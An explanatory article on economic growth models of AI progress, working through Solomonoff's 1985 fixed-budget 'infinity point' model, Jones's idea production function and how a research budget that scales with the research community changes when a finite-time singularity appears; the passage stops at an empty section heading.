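# Models of AI progress in which investment scales with the size of the research community

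## Researchers, money and the shapes of growth

Economic models of technological progress usually assume that researchers make discoveries that improve a technology, and that it improves faster when more researchers work on it. Artificial intelligence (AI) complicates this because AI systems can do some of the research themselves, so a better or cheaper system adds to the workforce that builds the next one. Several models describe this loop mathematically. Depending on their assumptions, the same few equations give progress that slows down, continues at a steady percentage rate, or runs to infinity at a finite date.

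The models join three quantities. The *effective research community*, C, is the total research capacity of a field in human-researcher equivalents: people plus the machines that do the same work. *Investment*, R, is the money that companies, governments and universities spend per year on enlarging that community, whether they hire people or buy computing power. *Efficiency*, x, is the research capacity that a dollar, or a unit of computing power, buys at a given time. Three links connect them:

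1. Money enlarges the community. In symbols, dC/dt = R·x, where dC/dt is the rate at which C grows.
2. The community raises efficiency. Researchers find better methods and cheaper hardware, so x rises faster when C is larger.
3. Investment responds to the size of the community, or to what the community produces.

Modellers differ most on the third link. Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model of AI progress keeps the budget fixed, while other modellers let it rise with the number of researchers or with economic output. This choice greatly affects predicted growth. A field that spends $100 million a year when $200,000 buys the capacity of one researcher adds 500 researcher-equivalents a year. If efficiency doubles, the same budget adds 1,000. If the budget also doubles, because a bigger field attracts more money, the field adds 2,000. Someone who sees only the faster growth cannot tell how much of it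 came from better technology and how much from spending.

The *investment response*, s, measures this third link. It is the percentage by which investment rises when the effective research community grows by 1%, so s is 0 for a fixed budget and 1 for a budget proportional to the community. The investment response is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity that a 1% change in another causes. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that when one quantity is a power of another, the elasticity is the exponent. A budget that grows with the square root of the community therefore has s = 0.5.

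### One equation for several kinds of growth

Let A stand for any growing quantity, such as a population, an economy or the efficiency of a technology, and suppose that it grows according to

dA/dt = k·A^n.

The constant k sets the speed of growth and the exponent n sets its shape. With n = 0, A gains the same amount every year, which is linear growth. With n = 1, it gains the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth with a constant doubling time. With n between 0 and 1, A keeps growing but its percentage growth rate falls. With n above 1, the percentage growth rate rises as a power of A, and the growth is *hyperbolic*.

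The table below starts three curves at A = 1, each growing at first by 10% a year.

| n | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 10th | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | 23.4 years | 187 years | 620 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 69 years |
| 1.5 | 5.9 years | 4.1 years | 2.9 years | 2.1 years | 3 months | 19.4 years |

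For n = 1.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never adds up to more than 1. Here the total is exactly 20 years. The curve has no finite value at that date, which mathematicians call a *finite-time singularity*. For any n above 1, the time to the singularity is 1/((n − 1)·g), where g is the growth rate at the start.

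The economist Robert Solow (1994) used the same arithmetic in *Perspectives on Growth Theory* to show that output can become infinite in finite time even if it rises only slightly more than in proportion to capital. He imagined a country that invests a tenth of its output, owns capital worth about one year's output, and produces output equal to its capital raised to the power 1.05. There, 20% more capital yields a bit more than 21% more output, a departure from strict proportion that Solow thought might be too small to show up in data. Output still becomes infinite in about 200 years. The singularity is very far off only if the exponent is extremely close to 1. For it to be a million years away, the exponent would have to be about 1.00001.

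Solow also gave a test for whether growth that does not follow a power law has a singularity. It does if the times the curve spends at each level on its way up add to a finite total. *Superexponential* growth, which means any growth whose percentage rate keeps rising, can fail this test, so it is a wider class than hyperbolic growth.

Steady exponential growth needs an exponent of exactly or very nearly 1. In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones (2004) argued that every model of sustained exponential growth contains a knife-edge assumption like this, and that the useful question is where to put it. He thought it was least objectionable for population growth, since people reproduce roughly in proportion to their number, and he saw little reason why ideas should grow the same way.

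Research budgets have no obvious natural exponent either. Suppose efficiency never improves, so x stays constant, and investment scales as C^s. Then dC/dt = (constant)·C^s, which is the growth equation with s in place of n. The community grows linearly if the budget is fixed (s = 0), exponentially if the budget is proportional to the community's size (s = 1), and hyperbolically if the budget rises more than proportionally (s > 1). A spending rule alone can therefore produce a singularity, even if research never improves efficiency.

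### How researchers raise efficiency

For the effect of researchers on technology, many modellers use a formula known as the idea production function. It comes from the economist Charles Jones. With C as the research effort and x as the state of the technology, it is

dx/dt = a·C^λ·x^(1−β),

where a is a constant. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, was answering a generation of growth models in which a larger research workforce meant permanently faster growth. The best known is Paul Romer's of 1990, which corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0: double the researchers, and the percentage growth rate doubles for good. Jones found that prediction at odds with the record of industrialised countries.

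The *duplication parameter*, λ, is the percentage by which the rate of progress rises when research effort rises by 1%. λ is below 1 if teams working in parallel sometimes make the same discovery or get in each other's way.

The *difficulty parameter*, β, describes how fast further improvements get harder to find as the technology advances. It is the net result of two opposing effects, which Jones called "standing on shoulders" and "fishing out". Past discoveries give researchers better tools, but researchers also tend to make the easiest discoveries first. When β is zero, a constant staff improves the technology by a constant percentage each year. When β is between 0 and 1, a constant staff still adds more to x each year than the year before, but the percentage gains shrink. When β is above 1, the absolute gains shrink too. With C held constant, the formula is again the growth equation,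 with n = 1 − β, so a fixed staff makes slower than exponential progress for any positive β.

Suppose a field's efficiency is improving by 10% a year, and its research staff then doubles and stays at the new size. If λ is 0.6, progress speeds up at once by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5, to roughly 15% a year. It then slows as further improvements become harder to find. If β is 0.4, the growth rate returns to 10% after about eight and a half years, by which time efficiency has multiplied by 2.8. If β is 1.2, it returns to 10% in under three years, with efficiency up by a factor of only 1.4.

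These multiples are 2^1.5 and 2^0.5, where each exponent is the ratio r = λ/β. This ratio is called the *returns to research*, which is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, when effort grows steadily. It also determines the long-run growth rate. If the research community grows by 4% a year and r is 0.5, efficiency growth settles at 2% a year.

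So far, the size of the research community, C, has been set outside the formula. If C instead grows with x, r = 1 can become a dividing line. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, an article from the research group Epoch AI, considers the case in which machines do all the research on a fixed stock of computing power. Doubling efficiency then doubles the effective research community, and the exponent on x becomes 1 − β + λ. Growth is hyperbolic when this exponent exceeds 1, which happens exactly when r exceeds 1.

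In this sum, 1 − β is the effect of past ideas on new ones, and λ is the effect that comes through the larger research community. Cunningham and colleagues generalise the sum. For a single technology with its outside inputs held fixed, they multiply the elasticities around each feedback loop, add the products, and compare the total with 1. Progress fizzles out if the total is below 1, is exponential if it equals 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. They add that elasticities can change as a technology advances, so a field may pass the threshold for a while and then drop back.

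The threshold for r also depends on how research is funded. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) analyse a case in which people reinvest part of economic output in capital, and the capital does the research. Growth is then hyperbolic when r + α is above 1, where α is the elasticity of output with respect to capital. If α is one third, a common benchmark, r needs to be only slightly above 0.67. A technology with r = 0.8 therefore slows down under Epoch AI's assumptions but reaches a singularity under these. The two set-ups differ in more than their funding, but they show that r alone does not determine the outcome.

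Jones wrote that economists had little reason to believe the usual smooth form of the idea production function was correct. One discovery can unlock many others, and a line of progress can also stall, as reductions in travel time from New York to San Francisco have. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the formula to US productivity, they could not statistically rule out that measured research effort had no effect. They did find an effect for Stockfish, an open-source chess program with unusually good records, but warned that people may put more work into a program when it looks promising. This would be an example of the third link, in which investment responds to progress, and it would make the effect of investment on progress hard to measure.

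Estimates of r have the same problems. When research effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, and Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring it that way in AI companies. This method can be badly wrong when growth is not steady. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the effort behind it by 23%, a ratio of 2.4. A fuller statistical fit by Erdil and colleagues put r at about 0.8, so the two estimates fall on opposite sides of 1.

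### What a singularity in a model means

Nobody who builds these models expects any quantity to become infinite. Solow said his 200-year calculation "should never be taken literally". A singularity marks the point where the equation no longer describes its subject, because something the modeller left out has become important, such as a shortage of materials or a step in the work that can't be sped up.

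Some growth theorists have gone further and rejected any equation that leads to a singularity. Sandberg describes one such argument in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. On this view, a plausible model of knowledge cannot reach infinity at a finite future date or start from zero at a finite past date. Only n = 1 meets both conditions. In the table above, the curve for n = 1.5 becomes infinite 20 years after the start, and the curve for n = 0.5, traced backwards, reaches zero 20 years before it.

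Sandberg objects that a simplified model need not hold for all time. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain singularities, and physicists treat those singularities as limits on where the theories apply. He would judge a growth model by how well it fits the past and present, well away from the singularity. This seems right, though a good fit does not show how long the equation will continue to hold.

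World population is the standard example. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two coauthors fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 historical estimates and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, population was then doubling about every 30 years, and the formula implied a doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. Actual population left the curve long before that; Sandberg dates the departure to 1970 and Shendruk to the 1990s. The equation had no term for what Jones and other economists call the demographic transition, in which population growth levels off and declines as countries become rich. On the predicted date, the Swiss journalist Philipp Reich checked the formula against United Nations data (Reich (2026), in *Heute sollte die Welt untergehen*, or "Today the world was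 supposed to end"). Rocha (2026) explains in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster and his coauthors gave the date with tongue in cheek and expected some form of control to hold population down first.

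## Solomonoff's 1985 model: a fixed budget spent on machine researchers

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, described this loop with an investment response of zero. A fixed sum each year buys machines that do computer science and help make computing cheaper. Hall (2013), in *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI*, calls this model arguably the first formal mathematical model of the technological singularity. Earlier writers, such as the statistician I. J. Good, had described runaway machine intelligence only in words.

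Ray Solomonoff attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop where artificial intelligence got its name. In 1960 he published the theory of algorithmic probability, a general method of prediction. According to Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026), he worked for most of his life without academic or industrial support.

### The milestones

Solomonoff listed seven milestones, A to G. A was the Dartmouth workshop itself. B, C and D were a general theory of problem solving, a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, and a computer that could read almost any English text. His equations concern the last three:

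- Milestone E is a machine with roughly a human's general problem-solving capacity in the fields it is designed for, presumably mathematics, science and industry.
- Milestone F is a machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community.
- Milestone G is a machine with many times that capacity.

Solomonoff thought Milestone B was the critical bottleneck and might take from 1 to 50 years. C and D could follow within 5 or 10 years, and E a few years later.

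Going from E to F would then mostly require buying hardware. Training the first machine is very expensive, but copying its memory into a second one is cheap, so each additional artificial scientist costs little more than its hardware. Solomonoff estimated that several thousand scientists and engineers at most were responsible for advances in computer science, and he treated 10,000 copies of the machine as equivalent to them. The price of computing was halving about every four years, and he expected F to come not much more than ten years after E.

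The copies would be computer scientists, so they would also speed up the fall in price, a feedback that Solomonoff's equations describe. He reasoned that once there were as many artificial researchers as human ones, the price would halve every two years instead of every four.

### The two equations

Let C be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with C = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also set to 1 at the start, and let R be the constant rate of spending on machines. Then

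dC/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = a·C

The first equation links money to research capacity. The left side of the second is the percentage growth rate of efficiency, x, which is therefore proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff writes A for the constant a. He chose its value so that the human community alone, with C = 1, would double x every four years. Under steady growth at rate a, a quantity doubles after (ln 2)/a years, so a = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.1733.

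The two equations combine into one:

1. R is constant, so differentiating the first equation gives d²C/dt² = R·dx/dt.
2. The second equation is another way of writing dx/dt = a·C·x. Substituting it gives d²C/dt² = a·C·(R·x).
3. R·x is just dC/dt, so d²C/dt² = a·C·dC/dt. The right-hand side is the derivative of a·C²/2.
4. Integrating both sides gives dC/dt = a·C²/2 plus a constant. At the start C = 1 and dC/dt = R, so the constant is R − a/2.

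The result is

dC/dt = a(C² − 1)/2 + R.

When C is large, the C² term dominates and the model reduces to the growth equation with n = 2. Growth is hyperbolic, and for any positive R the community's size becomes infinite at a finite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point".

The equation has an exact solution. If R is above a/2, the time to the infinity point is T = 2·arctan(k)/(a·k), where k = √(2R/a − 1). If R is below a/2, it is T = ln[(1 + m)/(1 − m)]/(a·m), where m = √(1 − 2R/a). The difference is too small to matter, but the exact times are each about a tenth of a year shorter than the published ones, which Sandberg repeats.

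To give R a value in dollars, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. If the price halves every four years, it falls by a factor of about 1,000 in forty years, so all 10,000 would then cost $100 million. He set the model's starting time at that point. One unit of money in the equations is therefore $100 million, which buys a second computer science community at the starting price. Spending $10 million a year buys a tenth of a community in the first year, so R = 0.1.

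| R | Spending per year | Published time to infinity | Exact time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | 4.62 years | 4.5 years |
| 0.1 | $10 million | 11.11 years | 11.0 years |
| 0.01 | $1 million | 21.51 years | 21.4 years |
| 0.001 | $100,000 | not given | 33.9 years |

In his example the clock starts in 2025 and the infinity point falls in about 2036.

### What the budget contributes

In the model, any budget above zero eventually leads to the infinity point, and a smaller budget only delays it. Cutting spending a thousandfold, from R = 1 to R = 0.001, delays it by less than thirty years. Even with no machines, the human researchers go on halving the price every four years, so a very small budget eventually buys a great deal.

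The next table separates the effect of spending from that of cheaper computing for R = 0.1. The second column holds the price of machines constant. The third assumes the price halves every four years, as it would if the machines did no useful research. The last column shows the full model.

| Years from start | C, price frozen | C, price halves every four years | C, full model |
|---|---|---|---|
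| 4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 11.6 |
| 10.9 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 118 |

Spending is the same in all three cases and totals about $110 million by the infinity point. Growth is linear if the price stays constant and roughly exponential if the price falls steadily. It reaches a singularity only when the machines contribute to research. The investment rule causes none of the acceleration, because the budget never rises.

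*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) summarises Solomonoff's x as computing power per dollar "which itself grows exponentially". Taken literally, this describes the third column, which never reaches infinity. In Solomonoff's second equation, x grows exponentially only while C stays constant.

For the first several years, the full model is hard to tell apart from ordinary progress. At year 4, the community is only 3% larger than steady price halving would have produced. Machines match the human community (Milestone F) after 5.3 years. The community reaches 100 times its original size after 10.9 years, about six weeks before the infinity point.

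### What the model leaves out

The number of human researchers stays fixed, so all growth in C comes from machines. Each machine counts as one scientist, and later machines are cheaper but no more capable. They never wear out and cost nothing to run. New machines start work as soon as someone pays for them, whereas *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) treats the time needed for each round of improvement as central.

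The strongest assumption is that research never gets harder, so the fiftieth halving of the price takes no more effort than the first. The second equation is the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 0, the same values as in Romer's growth model.

The fixed budget can be kept while this assumption is relaxed. Replace the second equation with dx/dt = a·C^λ·x^(1−β), and divide the first equation by it:

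dC/dx = (R/a)·x^β·C^(−λ).

Integrating shows that once C and x are large, C rises in proportion to x^((1+β)/(1+λ)). Putting this back into the equation for x gives growth with exponent

n = 1 + (λ − β)/(1 + λ).

With λ = 1 and β = 0, n is 1.5. In general, n exceeds 1 only if λ exceeds β, that is, if the returns to research, r, are above 1. This is the same threshold as in Epoch AI's case of fixed computing power. If r were about 0.8, as Erdil and colleagues estimated for the chess program Stockfish, a fixed budget would give growth at a falling percentage rate and no singularity. That estimate may not apply here, because Stockfish is software and x is the price of hardware. But Solomonoff's result for "any positive value of R" does depend on how fast research gets harder. With λ = 1, it holds only if β is below 1.

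### Solomonoff's own doubts

Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that his equations would break down, and he thought the weak assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. That fall had depended on a series of radically new technologies: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and large-scale integration. He saw enough new technology coming to continue it for several more orders of magnitude, but said that beyond that there was only faith based on past performance. He instead forecast that the community's capacity would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years, and he counted that increase as Milestone G.

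Solomonoff compared even a hundredfold increase to having a century's worth of inventions, from relativity and automobiles to fusion bombs and large computers, arrive in a single year.

He also added two afterthoughts when it was too late to change the paper. The first was that his price for brain-equivalent hardware might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10. If the price halved every four years, that would delay the model's starting date by about 6 to 13 years.

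Solomonoff's second correction had the opposite effect. He now thought he had overestimated the size of machine needed to match the computer science community, by at least the same factor and probably much more. He argued that two scientists working independently produce about twice as much as one, but two who communicate very well produce far more. People communicate mostly through speech, which is slow and gives poor access to another person's non-verbal ideas, whereas the parts of one large machine could share everything in full detail. He therefore expected a machine with n times the computing power to do much more than n times the science.

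His afterthought contradicts the usual assumption that λ is at most 1. If he was right, research capacity would rise faster than the computing power a budget buys, and the singularity would come sooner than his equations imply. He supported the idea with an analogy to human collaboration but no measurements, so it does not establish whether λ for machines is above or below 1.

### Later readings

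Sandberg starts the model's clock at Milestone E, the arrival of near-human machines, because computers add little to the research community before then. This fits the equations, in which the community at time zero consists only of people. He also points out that the model describes one technical community, not technology or the economy in general, although such a rapid fall in the price of computing would probably affect all of society.

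The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives the argument a different emphasis in *The Singularity*. He credits Solomonoff with the argument for a "speed explosion" and illustrates it with a version Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work, as the researchers experience them. Once machines do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The machines then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The infinite series takes four years in total.

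Chalmers distinguishes this from a "population explosion", a rapid increase in the number of artificial researchers, which he says Solomonoff also discusses. The 1985 equations are closer to the population version, because money buys more machines and C is their combined capacity, regardless of how fast each one thinks. The difference matters if research has steps that must happen in order, since doubling a machine's speed halves the time those steps take, but adding a second machine may not. Yudkowsky's version also has no budget, so it can't be used to study the effect of spending.

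*Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) treats "Solomonoff's law" as the basis of the most compelling argument for a singularity. It adds that if the argument is valid, Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power) in a sense predicts its own breakdown, through a sudden acceleration rather than the slowdown people usually expect.

One of Hall's two objections is that the model has no term for physical bottlenecks. Cheaper computing depends on ideas, but also on physical processes such as building the equipment that makes chips, transporting raw materials and shipping finished machines. If research sped up enormously, any of these steps could hold back the rest.

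Hall also objects that the model uses up infinite physical resources in a finite time. He imagined spending a fixed amount on each generation of machines, so as generations get shorter without limit, infinitely many of these payments fall within a few years. This is a fair criticism of the version he describes, but Solomonoff fixed spending per year, not per generation, so total spending stays finite. Solomonoff's equations instead require the computing power that a dollar buys to become infinite, so that $110 million can buy unlimited research capacity. Chalmers notes that known physics rules this out, though he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits.

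*Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) likewise predicts a finite but significant speed-up in practice and suggests that intellectual property law could become a serious bottleneck after Milestone F.

### How the inputs have held up

The price of computing fell much faster than Solomonoff assumed. In a 2006 lecture, which he summarised in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, he put the halving time at about 18 months and said he would be very surprised if the singularity took as much as 20 years. Hall fitted a curve to price data up to 2011 and found that computing had become 152,000 times cheaper since 1985, also about one halving every 18 months. At the rate Solomonoff assumed in 1985, one halving every four years, it would have become only about 90 times cheaper.

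With an 18-month halving time, a rises to 0.46, and the infinity point for R = 0.1 comes after 5.6 years instead of 11. The initial thousandfold fall in price takes 15 years instead of 40. The growth in the 1985 example would then have started in 2000 and reached infinity before 2006. Solomonoff's first afterthought allows the price of brain-equivalent hardware to be 3 to 10 times higher, but that adds only about two and a half to five years. Evidently, hardware did not hold AI back in those years. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that the biggest bottleneck was software, and Solomonoff himself had made everything depend on first reaching Milestone B, the general theory.

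That theory may not have been necessary. Hall pointed out that engineers built steam engines for a century before anyone worked out thermodynamics, and he expected working AI to arrive before a proper theory of it. Machines have begun to help with AI research gradually, whereas the equations assume they join all at once, at human level. Ord lists AI systems that have found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient method of matrix multiplication, helped write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them.

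Solomonoff's budget and community look small beside the chip industry. According to Hall, US semiconductor manufacturers spent about $12.75 billion a year on research and development over roughly the 15 years before he wrote, more than a thousand times Solomonoff's $10 million. They employed 62,000 non-production workers in 2007, though not all were researchers. R is the yearly budget divided by the cost of a machine equivalent of the whole community, so correcting the budget upward tenfold would multiply R by ten, while the same correction to the community's size would divide it by ten.

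Hall's figures also bear on whether progress gets harder. After adjusting for the wider economy, he found that US spending on chip research was statistically flat, and the number of non-production workers had fallen from 93,000 in 1997. Yet computing power per dollar rose faster than exponentially. The effective research community was growing even where the human staff was shrinking, because design software took over much of the work in the US. The industry also expanded considerably in other regions, especially Asia. The US figures are therefore not a clean measurement of β, although taken alone they suggest that it is zero or even negative. The use of design software is some evidence for Solomonoff's feedback from better computers to chip design.

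Solomonoff's assumption of a constant budget fits recent AI spending poorly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 Epoch AI finding that the world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months. This capacity serves every use of AI, not just research, so it is only a rough guide to C. If the price of computing still halves every 18 months, falling prices account for about 40% of that growth rate, and the rest has to come from spending that doubles roughly every 11 or 12 months.

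## What changes when the budget grows with the community

Once spending rises, a model needs a rule for how it rises. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil let it rise with the calendar. In his appendix *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V is the computing power that a unit of money buys. V is proportional to W, and at first W also grows in proportion to V, so knowledge grows exponentially. Kurzweil then adds N, the resources that society devotes to computation, and assumes that N grows exponentially too:

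dW/dt = (constant)·N·W.

The percentage growth rate of knowledge is now proportional to N. If knowledge initially grows by 10% a year and resources double every ten years, the growth rate reaches 20% after ten years, 40% after twenty and 80% after thirty. This double-exponential growth is faster than exponential, but W stays finite at every date.

All of the acceleration comes from N, since a constant N gives ordinary exponential growth. Solomonoff's fixed-budget model is the reverse case.

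Kurzweil's figures fit his equation poorly. He says computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century and every year by the time he wrote. Its growth rate therefore roughly tripled, and the equation implies that resources did too. But Kurzweil put resources at about a trillion dollars a year by 2005, and they were almost certainly less than a third of that in the age of mechanical calculators. Extra resources must have raised the growth rate much less than in proportion, which suggests that research gets harder or that parallel work overlaps.

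### Sandberg's objection

Kurzweil's verbal account differs from his equation. In the account, as Sandberg reproduces it, a process that becomes more cost-effective attracts more resources, which speed it up further. In the equation, resources (N) depend only on the date. Sandberg saw no clear reason for this, since growing knowledge (W) should enlarge the economy that pays for computing. He pointed out that any positive feedback from W to N would produce a finite-time singularity.

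Suppose N is proportional to W^ε for some positive ε. Then dW/dt is proportional to W^(1+ε), and the exponent is above 1 however small ε is. But the singularity may be far off. If knowledge at first grows by 10% a year and ε is 0.01, the singularity comes after 1,000 years.

Sandberg's "any" is slightly too strong, because if resources rise only with the logarithm of knowledge, growth is double-exponential and has no singularity. Kurzweil's appendix contains an equation of this form, dW/dt = W + W·ln W, although he justifies the logarithm by the value of networks rather than by investment.

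Kurzweil rejected exponents above 1 because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine with finite matter and energy. That is a reason to expect the equation to fail eventually, but it doesn't show that resources follow a fixed schedule until then.

### A proportional budget in Solomonoff's equations

Solomonoff's 1985 paper does not model a rising budget, but it is easy to add one to his equations by replacing the constant R with ρC, where ρ is the initial spending rate. This changes the investment response, s, from 0 to 1.

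1. The two equations become dC/dt = ρ·C·x and dx/dt = a·C·x.
2. Dividing the first by the second gives dC/dx = ρ/a, so the community grows by the same amount for every unit of extra efficiency.
3. Since C = x = 1 at the start, x = 1 + (a/ρ)(C − 1).
4. Substituting this into the first equation gives

dC/dt = C(ρ − a + aC).

For large C, the right-hand side is close to aC², so growth is hyperbolic. The time to the singularity is

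T = ln(ρ/a)/(ρ − a),

or 1/a, about 5.8 years, in the special case where ρ equals a. The table uses Solomonoff's value for a, and both budgets begin at the same level.

| Starting budget | Fixed budget | Proportional budget | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ($100 million a year) | 4.5 years | 2.1 years | 2.4 years |
| 0.1 ($10 million) | 11.0 years | 7.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 0.01 ($1 million) | 21.4 years | 17.5 years | 3.9 years |
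| 0.001 ($100,000) | 33.9 years | 29.9 years | 4.0 years |

Letting the budget grow with the community brings the singularity forward only modestly. The budget barely rises until the community has grown, and by then the fixed-budget version is also close to its singularity. For very small starting budgets, the gain approaches four years, the time it takes the price of computing to halve.

Growing the budget in proportion to the community speeds up growth but costs more. If the budget starts at $10 million a year, the community reaches 100 times its original size in 7.4 years, at a total cost of about $300 million. Annual spending has by then reached $1 billion, and it goes to infinity along with the community. With a fixed budget of $10 million a year, the community takes 10.9 years to reach the same size, at a total cost of about $109 million.

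The next table separates the effect of the spending rule from that of the machines' contribution to research. It shows the size of the community for a starting budget of $10 million a year. In the first two rows, the price of computing halves every four years regardless of what the machines do.

| Budget | Do machines speed up research? | Year 4 | Year 7 | Year 10 | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
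| Fixed | No | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.7 | None |
| Proportional | No | 1.8 | 3.9 | 14.7 | None |
| Fixed | Yes | 1.6 | 2.9 | 11.6 | 11.0 years |
| Proportional | Yes | 1.9 | 11.7 | – | 7.5 years |

In the second row, efficiency follows a schedule and the budget grows with the community, the reverse of their roles in Kurzweil's model. The community grows double-exponentially and at year 10 is larger than the one in the third row, but only the third row is about to reach a singularity. Under Solomonoff's assumptions, the machines' research therefore produces the singularity, and the rising budget brings it forward by a few years.

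### When research gets harder

This conclusion depends on Solomonoff's assumption that research never gets harder. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion (2026)* gives two examples of one-time gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

To allow for this, use the idea production function for efficiency and let the budget follow any power of the community's size:

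dC/dt = ρ·C^s·x

dx/dt = a·C^λ·x^(1−β)

The same method works again:

1. Dividing the first equation by the second gives dC/dx = (ρ/a)·C^(s−λ)·x^β.
2. Collecting the C terms on one side and integrating shows that C^(1+λ−s) eventually rises in proportion to x^(1+β), provided that s is below 1 + λ.
3. Efficiency therefore grows as C^((1+λ−s)/(1+β)).
4. Putting this into the equation for dC/dt gives growth in C with exponent

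n = 1 + [λ − β(1 − s)]/(1 + β).

A singularity requires n above 1, so λ must exceed β(1 − s). Dividing by β turns this into a condition on the returns to research, r = λ/β:

**r > 1 − s.**

With a fixed budget, s is 0 and r must exceed 1, as in the previous section. If the budget grows with the square root of the community, r only has to exceed 0.5. If the budget grows in proportion to the community, the threshold is 0, so any positive λ is enough.

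In the last case, growth cannot settle at a steady rate, however quickly research becomes harder. This is because a proportional budget makes the community grow exponentially even when efficiency is constant. This growth can keep efficiency rising despite the increasing difficulty, and each rise in efficiency makes the community grow faster still.

In this case β only delays the singularity. With λ = 1 and a starting budget of $10 million, the singularity comes after 7.5 years if β is 0, 12.8 years if β is 1 and 19.2 years if β is 2.

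### The same technology under four budgets

In this example, r = 0.8, close to the estimate for Stockfish, with λ = 0.8 and β = 1. The starting budget is again $10 million a year, and efficiency initially doubles every four years.

| Investment response, s | Exponent, n | Long-run growth of the community | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | Percentage rate falls | None |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | Steady, about 15% a year | None |
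| 0.5 | 1.15 | Hyperbolic | 43 years |
| 1 | 1.40 | Hyperbolic | 14.6 years |

With a fixed budget, the growth rate rises from 10% to about 12% a year while efficiency improves quickly, and then declines. The researchers are equally productive in all four rows, so whether this technology slows down or reaches a singularity depends only on the spending rule. If r were above 1, a singularity would occur in every row, and the rule would affect only when it happens.

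Two recent papers reach compatible results in more general models. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) adds the feedback directly from capability to the feedback through computing power, data and energy. A singularity requires a total above 1, and resources that respond to capability can make up the shortfall. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that growth becomes explosive if technological and economic feedback together overcome diminishing returns. In that model, investment comes from economic output rather than scaling with the size of the research community.

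### Machines that wear out

Solomonoff's model assumes that machines never wear out. If a fifth of them wore out each year and the number of human researchers stayed constant, the singularity would come later. Numerical solutions with λ = 1 and β = 0 put it at about 12.3 years instead of 11.0 for a fixed budget of $10 million, and at about 8.4 years instead of 7.5 for a proportional budget. It still occurs because the human researchers keep making machines cheaper, so purchases eventually exceed losses.

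The result is less secure if the whole community needs constant replacement, people included. With a proportional budget and a yearly loss rate δ, the community's size is

C = 1 + (ρ/a)(x − 1) − (δ/a)·ln x.

For ρ = 0.1 and a loss rate of 20% a year, the community shrinks by 22% before efficiency has improved enough for it to recover, then grows to a singularity. If the loss rate is above about 34%, the community shrinks to nothing before it can recover. A proportional budget worsens the decline, because funding falls as the community shrinks.

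Jafari and colleagues find a similar threshold for reinvested capital. Suppose investment adds 0.1·K^1.5 to a capital stock K each year and wear removes 0.2·K. The two balance at K = 4, so a smaller stock shrinks and a larger one grows to a singularity. Nothing in their equation makes new capital cheaper over time, so a singularity requires reinvestment to rise more than proportionally with capital.

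*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that companies write off their AI chips over five or six years, but some investors question whether the chips last that long. The paper estimates that a particular version of an AI model loses value at 3.2 log points a year, which leaves about 4% of its value after twelve months.

That number would be far above the threshold, but using it as δ would be a mistake. The old version loses value because competitors have better models, though it can still do as much research as before. The equations already count better technology as a rise in x.

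Replacing obsolete hardware can still reduce the money available for expansion. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that frequent replacement raises capital spending relative to revenue and leaves companies with less free cash. The investment firm Research Affiliates estimates in *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (2026) that more than half of the capital spending projected for 2026 by the largest cloud companies replaces obsolete hardware. The estimate depends on assumptions about how quickly hardware loses value. If half of a proportional budget of $10 million added no capacity, the singularity in Solomonoff's equations would move from 7.5 to 10.1 years. The condition r > 1 − s would not change, because halving ρ does not affect s.

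### A ceiling on spending

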